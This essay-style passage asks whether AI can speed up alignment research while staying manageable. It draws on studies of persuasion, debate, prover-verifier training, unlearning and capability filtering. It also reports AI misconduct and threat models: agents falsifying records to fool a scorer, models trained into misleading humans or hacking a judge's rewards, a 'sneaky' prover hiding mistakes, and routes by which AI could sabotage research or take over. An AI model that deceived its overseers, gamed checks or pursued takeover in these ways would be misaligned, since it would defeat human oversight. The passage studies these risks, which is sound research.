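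The evidence on concealment is the hardest to interpret, because the public learns only about agents that somebody caught. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, in what looked like simple experiments. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators, and the changes were easy to spot. But METR points out that more skilful falsification would have been harder to find, so it can't rule out that it missed some.

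Reading a model's written reasoning may not solve this problem either, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* argues that developers also need other ways to check a model's alignment. A simulated network like Zero Energy could provide better evidence about a model's strategic reasoning if a skilled security team defended it and the model had to stay hidden for weeks after getting in.

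## Can an AI explain research well without being good at manipulation?

Explaining research is the clearest example of a skill that makes an AI both more useful for alignment research and harder to manage. To explain a failed experiment well, an AI has to predict what its readers will check, so that it can put the important facts where they will look. It would need to make the same prediction to hide the failure. Researchers can't use or check an assistant's work if it can't make unfamiliar results understandable, but an assistant that can do this may also be able to talk them into a mistake.

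### Explanation, persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on what people believe or do that they could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

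They admit that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

The taxonomy has no separate category for explanation, which differs from persuasion in its aim. Someone who persuades wants the listener to end up with a particular belief, while someone who explains wants her to understand a claim well enough to judge it, and can succeed even if she rejects it.

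Suppose an AI has tested whether a new training method makes models more honest, and the method passed four tests and failed one. The AI explains the result if it shows a researcher how the tests worked and what they left out, so that she could argue for or against the method. It persuades her rationally if it gives her good reasons to adopt the method. It manipulates her if it puts the failed test on page 90 because it predicts that she will stop reading before then. It could use the same prediction to put the failed test on page 1, where she would see it.

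### What makes AI persuasive

Detailed knowledge of the individual reader seems to add little to an AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each model argued for a set position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Personalising the arguments added only about 0.4 points. Withholding knowledge of human psychology from a model might therefore do little to stop it from persuading people.

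Whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be why the models were more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use made-up facts, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims.

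A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with people in 18,978 text conversations. On political issues, the models moved opinions 8.2 points more than random members of the public did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research.

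The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity.

Much of the models' advantage came from speed. They wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the models were limited to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

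People could barely tell which claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A developer who rates explanations by how much readers feel they have learned may therefore be training a model to persuade.

These were short chats between strangers about politics, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Alignment researchers' expertise might protect them a little, since the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But researchers would talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody knows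 whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

### Can readers tell right from wrong?

A good explanation should make readers better at telling correct claims from wrong ones. Let *A* be the share of correct claims that readers accept and *W* the share of wrong claims that they accept. Discrimination is the difference,

*A* − *W*.

One way to measure how well an AI explains research is *A* − *W*, where *A* is the share of correct claims that readers accept and *W* is the share of wrong claims that they accept. The difference is 1 if readers accept every correct claim and reject every wrong one, and 0 if they accept both equally often. A more persuasive AI can raise *A* and *W* together, so the number of people it convinces is a poor measure of how well it explains.

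Suppose an AI gives a researcher 100 claims, of which 60 are correct. At first she accepts 70% of the correct claims and 30% of the wrong ones. Then the AI learns to write more convincingly, and she accepts 90% of the correct claims and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims she accepts, out of 60 | 42 | 54 |
| Wrong claims she accepts, out of 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 30 points |
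| Correct share of the claims she accepts | 78% | 69% |
| Claims she judges correctly, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

A test of her overall accuracy would miss the change, because she still judges 70 claims out of 100 correctly. She accepts 12 more correct claims, but also twice as many wrong ones as before. That might be acceptable in a search for promising ideas, where a wrong idea wastes a week of work, but it would be terrible if the claims were about whether a model is safe to release.

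Discrimination alone can mislead too. If *p* is the share of all claims that are correct, then for every wrong claim she accepts, the number of correct claims she accepts is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *A* / *W*.

This number falls from 3.5 to 2.25 in the example. It depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so it can fall even when discrimination, which depends on their difference, improves. If a more persuasive AI raised a very cautious reader's acceptance rate from 30% to 90% for correct claims and from 5% to 50% for wrong ones, her discrimination would improve from 25 points to 40. But the share of her accepted claims that were correct would fall from 90% to 73%. Evaluators should therefore report both acceptance rates.

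The share of correct claims also matters. If the research became harder and only 30 of the 100 claims were correct, a reader who accepted 90% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones would accept 27 correct claims and 42 wrong ones.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training a model on approval can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. They trained small models to win approval from an automatic stand-in for human judges, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training barely made the answers more correct. On questions about a long text, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment. For computer programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

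Faults in the experiment may explain much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the texts very short. In about 86–88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge didn't have access to the text, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

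When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer exploited the judge. The exploitation also disappeared with the newer model and the shortened texts, so the original result depended on which model was used. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how strongly ordinary training makes models misleading.

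### Giving the reader a second side

A reader may judge an argument better if another AI attacks it. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological questions that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

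After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3%.

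Still, judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment chose between only two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also asked some judges a related question that the debate hadn't covered. This comes closer to testing explanation, because someone who has understood a point should be able to use it elsewhere. Accuracy on these questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise could easily be due to chance.

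Debate was less reliable with AI judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest when debate works. They paired strong models with weaker judges on coding problems and visual puzzles, and let a critic agree or disagree with each proposed answer.

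In three of five pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often when it heard from the critic as well as the answer's author. It rejected correct answers about as often as before, so it became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. So a critic helps if it can spot errors the judge would miss and the judge checks its objections.

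### Reducing what readers must take on trust

A persuasive AI has the least room to mislead people when it gives a formal proof, because a program checks every step and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. A person still has to check that the theorem means what the AI claims. For example, an AI might prove that a model never deceives its users, but define "deceive" to cover only false statements. The proof could then be valid even if the model misleads users by leaving things out. Also, most experimental results can't be formally proved.

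Reproducible code suits experiments better. A researcher can rerun the AI's code to see whether it gives the same numbers. This protects her against invented results, but not against a badly chosen experiment or a report that leaves out the failures. Her own tests may also miss errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a person had written, while those from the original model typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Chandna and colleagues note that a tight length limit may have encouraged this.

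Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained one model to play two roles. It earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. Between rounds, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

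As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. So helpful solutions that were easier for the small model to check were also easier for people. The same network had learned both to write clearer solutions and to hide its mistakes better, and only the role in its instructions determined which it did. Such training can produce an excellent explainer, but that explainer will still be capable of manipulation.

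The helpful model also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports a way to avoid this loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem and a second translates the solution into a form that a weaker system can check. A developer might then be able to use a less capable model to explain the solution, though the translation would have to be faithful.

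A model can learn a judge's weaknesses if the judge stays the same throughout training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its answers became less accurate. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

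The critic could also cheat. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle points clearly. Kenton and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

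That trade-off applies to fixed report formats in general. A short form with set headings takes away the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found in long, fast messages, and it can require an AI to list its failed experiments. However, their experiment measured how far opinions moved, so it doesn't show that shorter messages make readers better at rejecting false claims. A fixed format also has no heading for a problem that nobody foresaw, so a report can be true under every heading and still leave that problem out. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

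### Arguments without an answer key

These methods work worst for conceptual research. For example, an AI might argue that a certain kind of system could never have goals of its own. No one could check that argument by running code, and if the AI gave a formal proof, people would then dispute its definition of a goal. Training in the style of Kirchner and colleagues needs problems with known answers to decide which solutions count as correct, and this question has no known answer.

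Debate is more promising because it needs no answer key during training. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only afterwards, to check whether the judge was still reliable. Without that check, they couldn't have told whether training had succeeded or the model had learned to exploit the judge, since rewards rise in both cases. A developer who trained a model on philosophical arguments would face this problem, because there is no answer key to check the judge against.

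*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on questions to which even the debaters had no established answer. It found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. That would help a judge if the models' beliefs were usually right, but nobody can confirm that they are when the question is conceptual and still open.

Asking several reviewers to agree may not solve the problem either. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a question, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed when the judges differed from one another, so a varied panel might do better. In their experiments with people, a weighted vote was the most accurate method, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

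Readers' ability to tell correct claims from wrong ones is also hard to measure here, because evaluators have to know which claims are wrong. Evaluators could plant errors in arguments, as Carlsmith suggests, or use old disputes that researchers have since settled. Both would help, but readers could do well on these tests and still accept a new kind of mistake.

### One skill, two thresholds

If explaining and manipulating draw on the same skill, then AI is useful but still manageable within a single interval of that skill. The interval starts where an AI explains well enough for researchers to use its work and ends where it can mislead people badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Good science writers can make difficult research clear without being able to talk whole societies into disaster, which suggests that the interval isn't empty. Models that beat champion debaters moved opinions by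 only about 14 points in one conversation, and most of that effect faded within a year.

The upper end of the interval depends on whom the AI would have to manipulate, though. Manipulating everyone would take far more skill than any system has shown. But in one of Greenblatt's routes to takeover, an AI gets sabotaged alignment research accepted, and for that it might only have to convince the few people who review the research. Those reviewers would already trust the AI and read its reports every day.

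## Can dangerous capabilities be left out while useful ones are kept?

A developer can't easily remove an AI's ability to mislead its readers while keeping its ability to explain research to them. Other capabilities may be easier to separate. Before leaving one out, a developer has to know that alignment research doesn't need it and that training can produce the rest of the system without also producing it. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses probably meets both conditions. Planning is the hard case because some researchers think it meets neither.

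### Red cars and blue cars

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this question in a long written conversation in 2021. Ngo suggested that AI systems could help solve the alignment problem before any of them could take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment was an unusually dangerous job to give an AI, because it seemed to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

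Yudkowsky compared leaving out dangerous capabilities while keeping useful ones to building a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. A developer might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but cannot make it excellent at driving red cars without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought research and taking over the world also share something, roughly a search for actions whose results score well against a goal. He admitted he had never had much luck explaining the details.

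He made a partial exception for formal proofs. A system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge memory for shallow patterns with a lot of search, without needing to think about the physical world. Science is harder, because people have to understand the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to design experiments. Alignment research usually involves all three, and designing an experiment is already a kind of planning, because it means looking for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses.

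Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, set out a similar view step by step. People can describe the result they want from hard research, such as a cure for cancer, but not the steps that lead there. The obstacles along the way are too varied for an AI to memorise a response to each. It is more efficient for the AI to keep the goal in view and work out a way past each obstacle when it appears. Gillen and Barnett call such behaviour approximately consequentialist. A purely consequentialist goal satisfies

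P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state),

which means that once we know how things turned out, knowing what the AI did tells us nothing more about whether it succeeded. Any limits on its methods have to come from separate rules, and simple rules have loopholes. A ban on actions that recognisably kill people, for instance, would hardly stop a determined murderer, who could find a less obvious way.

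They add that new research requires skills that nobody could have included in the training. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, because they needed them for the bomb. If a person has to decide what an AI learns next, she has to understand the problem about as well as the AI does, and the work slows to her pace. If she approves whatever it asks to learn, the AI is in effect directing its own learning. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on an AI lacking certain capabilities, because an AI that can learn whatever its research requires may also learn something it was safer without.

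### How much research needs that kind of planning?

Ngo replied that evolution shaped people to compete with rivals and hardly at all to do science, so building an AI that matches Einstein at science should be much easier than building one that is equally good at seizing power. He also thought training could leave useful gaps in an AI's abilities. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might analyse them brilliantly but forget what it was doing after a month, because its training never required long-term memory.

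Yudkowsky accepted that science was easier in this sense, but thought people would overestimate how far they could push it before dangerous abilities appeared too. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) that could then handle about 4,000. He also warned that information can leak past a limit on memory. Something like this happened in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise in July 2026, when later agents found and used accounts an earlier one had left behind.

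Yudkowsky and Ngo both thought that ignorance biases people's guesses about whether two abilities can be separated. Yudkowsky argued that someone who doesn't know what the abilities share will think they are easier to separate than they are. Ngo pointed out that someone who doesn't know how each ability works will tend to assume they go together, and Yudkowsky agreed. For example, a person who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see could also hear.

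Gillen and Barnett's argument also seems to cover too much, since a chess program pursues an outcome and responds to obstacles that nobody foresaw, yet endangers no one. One reply in the comments under their report is that the hard part is keeping an AI's efforts within a narrow domain like chess, because science is usually a task in the real world. This reply works well for chemistry but less clearly for alignment research, much of which takes place entirely inside computers. That is a narrower domain than a chemistry laboratory, but it is also where an AI would do any hacking.

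A more important question is how much research the AI has to do. Gillen and Barnett have in mind an AI that speeds up alignment research thirtyfold. By Amdahl's law, even an AI that worked instantly would have to take over

1 − 1/30 ≈ 97%

of the work to achieve that. To double the pace, it would need to take over only half. They could be right that no safe system can do nearly everything, and the band could still contain systems that do half.

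Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects something like this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he predicts that AI will suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he expects it to greatly speed up alignment research too. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first with many people involved. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about consequentialism "too sloppy" to support its conclusions, though he gives little argument for most of his own disagreements.

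The evidence from 2026 partly supports Christiano, because AI systems became useful for coding and running experiments before they were good at planning research. But people still do much of that planning. As they hand more of it to AI systems, those systems will have the planning ability that Yudkowsky worries about, whether in a single model or in the group of models that runs the project.

The results from the simulated network Zero Energy are less reassuring because they raise the possibility that persistence develops earlier in hacking than in open-ended research. If so, a system could become dangerous in some ways without ever becoming a good independent researcher.

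Another reply, which Carlsmith makes against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is that a useful AI need not be motivated by long-term outcomes. If he is right, an AI could plan very well for its users without having any plans of its own. This would make the AI much safer, but it wouldn't bring it back below the upper edge of the range, which depends on an AI's capabilities, not its motivations.

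### Subjects that alignment research can't avoid

Alignment research also deals with risky subjects. A researcher who tests whether models are honest has to think about how they might deceive people. Tests of whether an AI can escape involve computer security, and studies of how AIs might bargain with one another involve game theory.

Carlsmith agrees that these subjects are more dangerous than those of a narrower science, and he counts this in favour of plans that use AI for something else, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). But he thinks most of those plans would require companies to hold back AI development for a long time. He also points out that models already learn about psychology, game theory and security from internet text, so a developer who kept them away from alignment research would lose their help and gain little safety. He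 concludes that the extra risk is worth taking.

His argument depends on how developers train models today. Keeping an AI away from these subjects would achieve much more if developers removed them from the training text. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined that a workable approach would be about 98% avoiding topics close to dangerous inventions, and 2% thinking very carefully about one of them.

### Designs with deliberate gaps

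In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant asked researchers to put more effort into AI that doesn't model people at all, including what they want, how they think and what they will approve of. One of their reasons is that people can check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and the plan looks good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, the plan probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what impresses planners, it may have found a bad plan that looks good. They compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, which makes her marks a less reliable measure of how well she knows the subject.

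Their other main reason is that bugs would do less harm. A programming error that reversed the goal of a system for solving abstract puzzles would make it solve them badly, but the same error in a system built around human preferences could make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. It would also take only a small change to turn a system that understands people well into one that manipulates them.

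This system would be far less useful for alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend, because it would have no concept of intention. It could still help with containment, formal specifications and ways of measuring side effects, all of which Kumar and Garrabrant mention. Even then, developers would have trouble telling it what to do. They couldn't train it on human approval, because that would teach it about the people giving the approval, and the same problem would rule out some kinds of human oversight. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them.

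Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI", one of eleven proposals he compared in 2020, would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Researchers would inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Such a system might prove theorems or design a better computer chip. But it couldn't learn from research papers in the ordinary way, since people wrote them for other people, and it couldn't explain its results. It might help with the mathematical part of alignment research but little else.

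*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes leaving out open-ended agency while keeping the knowledge. Drexler imagines many separate AI services, each with a limited task, instead of one general agent. In his example, a translation service may need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but it uses this knowledge to translate a text and then stops. Services could also design and test new services, so AI research could speed up without any single system pursuing its own goals.

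Drexler's services could do a lot of alignment research, including coding, running tests and criticising papers. But no single system would carry a project from an open question to an answer, so people would have to connect the pieces. Drexler argued that general agents would add no compelling value. AI companies evidently disagree, since they now sell agents that work for hours on their own. A limited task can also be dangerous. A service that only finds flaws in software has no long-term goals, but a criminal could do great harm with it. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the remaining risks, and says researchers need to study how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

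The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025 would have even less agency. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. It would have no goals and take no actions. It could suggest hypotheses, estimate how likely an experiment is to work and judge whether another AI's plan is dangerous, but people or other software would have to run the experiments.

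A difficulty with a Scientist AI is that someone could ask it for a plan. If a program repeatedly asked it which action would most likely achieve a goal and then carried out the answer, the two together would act as an agent. Yudkowsky made a related point to Ngo about AI that only predicts text. If the text describes skilled planning, predicting it well requires much of the same ability. A Scientist AI might therefore be safe because of how people use it, even though it has the ability to plan.

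Some researchers classify such designs by which of three properties they limit: autonomy, generality or intelligence. A system that is strong in all three is the most worrying, so a developer would limit at least one. STEM AI limits generality, Scientist AI limits autonomy, and Drexler's services each limit both. Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. If a model has never learned about people, that knowledge can't simply be switched on, but a customer can give a model more autonomy in an afternoon by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop.

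### Filtering what a model reads

Developers can try to leave out a narrower set of abilities by controlling the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They searched the documents for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to select which of the flagged documents to remove. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining text.

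An example with invented numbers shows why two stages help. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous. A keyword search flags 980 of them, along with 3% of the harmless ones (29,970), so the language model has to read about 31,000 documents instead of a million. If it removes 95% of the dangerous documents it reads and 10% of the harmless ones, the developer removes 931 dangerous documents and loses only 0.3% of the harmless ones, but 69 dangerous documents remain.

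The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, while their general abilities hardly changed. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant texts, it took far more training than undoing earlier methods did. However, the models were fairly small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

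A more basic weakness of filtering is that the models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the question. A model with access to a search engine could therefore look up and use what it had not learned in training.

The imaginary coder was outside the band only because it reached 7 on the biological route to catastrophe, where the danger threshold is 5. If filtering lowered its biology score to 3, it would reach only 3 on that route and 2 on the escape route, which would put it back in the band. It would be just as useful, because alignment research hardly ever needs virology. But if a user could give it the papers that were filtered out, its score on the biological route might return to 7.

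### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge after training, which is much cheaper than starting again. In 2024 Li and colleagues published a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, known as WMDP, together with a method for making models fail it. Let *h*(*x*) be the pattern of activity inside the model when it reads text *x*. Their method adjusts the model to reduce

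‖*h*(*x*_f) − *c*·*u*‖² + α‖*h*(*x*_r) − *h*₀(*x*_r)‖²,

where *x*_f is a text to forget, *x*_r is an ordinary text to retain, and *h*₀ is the activity in the original model. The direction *u* is random, *c* sets how far to push the activity in that direction, and α sets how much the ordinary texts count. The first term therefore scrambles the model's activity when it reads about a dangerous subject, and the second keeps everything else as it was.

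Scores on the dangerous questions fell almost to the level of guessing, with only a small loss of general ability. Performance in closely related subjects, such as virology and computer security, fell more than general ability did. But most of the knowledge was still in the model, although it was harder to reach. Other researchers soon found they could restore much of it by briefly training the model on a few examples, even ones that had nothing to do with the dangerous subject.

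Later researchers tried to make unlearning last. Some of them simulated attacks during training so that the model learned to resist retraining, but other researchers broke several of these defences by changing the details of the attack. A more promising method is to train a fresh model to imitate the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning. The fresh model is not trained on the hidden knowledge, so an attacker can recover much less. This method takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, though it can take less than training a new model on filtered data.

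### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives dangerous knowledge its own place in the network. In ordinary training, every document can change every part of a model. Gradient routing changes the update to

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·*m*ᵢ(*x*)·*g*ᵢ,

where θᵢ is one of the model's adjustable numbers, *g*ᵢ is the gradient, which shows how changing that number would affect the model's error, and η sets the size of the step. The new element is the mask, *m*ᵢ(*x*), which depends on the document *x*. If the document is about virology, the mask is 1 in a reserved part of the network and 0 elsewhere, so only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer deletes that part.

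This works better than filtering when some dangerous documents are unlabelled, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise in virology, it tends to pick up virology from those documents too. In follow-up work from 2025, researchers used the method to remove biology from small models, which slightly reduced general performance. Restoring the knowledge took several times as much retraining as it did after Li and colleagues' method. Nobody has shown that reserving part of a model works as well in one as large as today's best.

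It also lets a developer make two versions from one training run. Vetted biologists could use the complete model, while everyone else would get the version without the removable part.

### Locking a capability away

Companies mostly restrict access to dangerous capabilities rather than removing them. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has tighter restrictions on risky subjects such as hacking. The table compares this approach with methods that try to remove the capability.

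| Method | When developers apply it | Can approved experts use the ability? | What happens if someone steals the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Before training | No | The thief has to teach it the missing knowledge |
| Unlearning | After training | Only in an unedited copy | Brief retraining often restores the knowledge |
| Removable parts | During training | Yes, in the complete version | The complete version still has the knowledge |
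| Restricted access | When people use the model | Yes | The thief gets the whole ability |

Restricted access works even for abilities that nobody knows how to remove, and a company can tighten or loosen it within days. This is a big advantage when the ability is hacking, because defenders of computer systems need the same skill as attackers. But the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra with its filters off showed that such restrictions can leave a lot of ability in place. Restrictions also work best against catastrophes that start with a customer's request. If a misaligned model is working inside the company that built it, the safeguards on the public version do little to stop it.

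Restrictions raise the level of capability that is still manageable for a given route to harm, while removing an ability lowers the system's own capability on that route. A removed ability stays removed even if the safeguards fail, so removal is more valuable when alignment research doesn't need the ability.

### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

All the successful removals so far have been of specific knowledge, which is well suited to removal. Developers can find the documents that contain it. A model usually can't work out the details for itself, such as which of several laboratory procedures fails in practice. Alignment research also rarely needs it. The details of a nuclear weapon's design would probably be as easy to leave out as the details of a virus.

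Coding fails on each of these points. Alignment researchers need it more than almost anything else, and a model that understands how programs work can discover security flaws that nobody has written about. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, which might slow a weak model, but training on ordinary programming would rebuild much of the hacking skill. Restricting access to that skill is therefore more realistic than trying to leave it out.

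Nearly everything people write reflects an understanding of people. A developer could remove textbooks on persuasion, but an AI could learn much the same things from novels, court reports and arguments on internet forums. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to learn about people, but it would also know nothing about existing research. The best compromise may be to have one system that knows little about people run experiments and another, which people watch more closely, explain the results.

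Planning is probably the hardest capability to leave out. It isn't contained in any set of documents that developers could filter out, and almost any long task can teach it, including the research projects they want AI to complete. Ngo's idea of an AI that can't stay coherent on a task for more than a few days is the most practical version, because developers can choose how long the training tasks last. But companies are training their models on longer tasks, since customers want agents that can finish a week's work. So no known method can reliably preserve the gap that keeps the coder at (9, 2) in the band, and developers have strong commercial reasons to close it.

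## Will AI development pass through the region?

Even if the band exists, AI developers might never build a system inside it, or they might build one and replace it with a dangerous successor a few months later. The band's usefulness depends on the path and speed of development across the chart of capabilities.

### The case that developers will miss it

Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, starts from Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on computers. Rogero thinks this much ability, combined with the speed and number of AI copies, could be enough to take over the world. He puts the chance at about 60%.

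Rogero also expects such an AI to realise that its goals differ from its developers'. Instructions are full of trade-offs, and an AI that asked a person about every one would never finish anything. If its developers tell it to ask only about the important ones, it has to judge which ones are important. An AI that can do this is good at reconciling conflicting values, so it would probably notice conflicts that involve its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want, because that is what alignment research is about. Rogero is over 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment could ask itself why it should do so.

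Rogero doesn't think weaker AIs would help. He quotes a colleague who expects them to admit that they are stumped, see that helping isn't in their interest, lead people confidently in the wrong direction, or visibly get nowhere. If there is a range in which AI is useful but still manageable, Rogero expects it to be small and hard to hit with current tools. He also expects the leading companies to "blow right past it". In a poll attached to the post, he gave a 2% chance that they will find it and stay there.

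That 2% applies to a narrower case than the band. Rogero's sweet spot requires an AI that can solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment. A system in the band only has to speed up the research, and it may fully understand its own goals as long as it can't cause a catastrophe by acting on them. But Rogero doubts this easier version too, writing in the comments that he doesn't expect AIs to make meaningful progress on alignment until they are catastrophically dangerous.

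Claude Opus 4.8 has fixed known faults in small models, which is evidence against this if such fixes are meaningful progress. Rogero could reply that they aren't, because he thinks partial progress on alignment makes powerful systems hardly any safer.

### What Greenblatt accepts and disputes

Greenblatt replied in the comments on Rogero's post and accepted much of it. He agrees that the AIs in his thought experiment would be a serious threat. He thinks that if people deployed them widely for several years without strong precautions, the AIs could probably take over without becoming more capable. He also doesn't claim that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate safety research, since relying on an AI for all of that work would give it the chance to take over.

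So if AI counts as useful only once it can replace human researchers, neither of them expects any AI to be both useful and manageable. They disagree about how much help weaker systems can give and how dangerous an AI that could replace researchers would have to be.

Greenblatt thinks an AI will probably reach full automation without being wildly superhuman in general. He would be wrong if one necessary skill lagged so far behind that the others were extraordinary by the time it was good enough. Suppose full automation takes a score of 120 on every research skill, where a skilled professional scores 100. If an AI's judgement stays at 90% of its coding score, its coding will be at about 133 when its judgement reaches 120. If its judgement stays at half its coding score, its coding will be at 240, which would probably be far above the upper edge on any route that depends on hacking. Greenblatt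 adds that it might help a lot if developers deliberately worked on the lagging skills.
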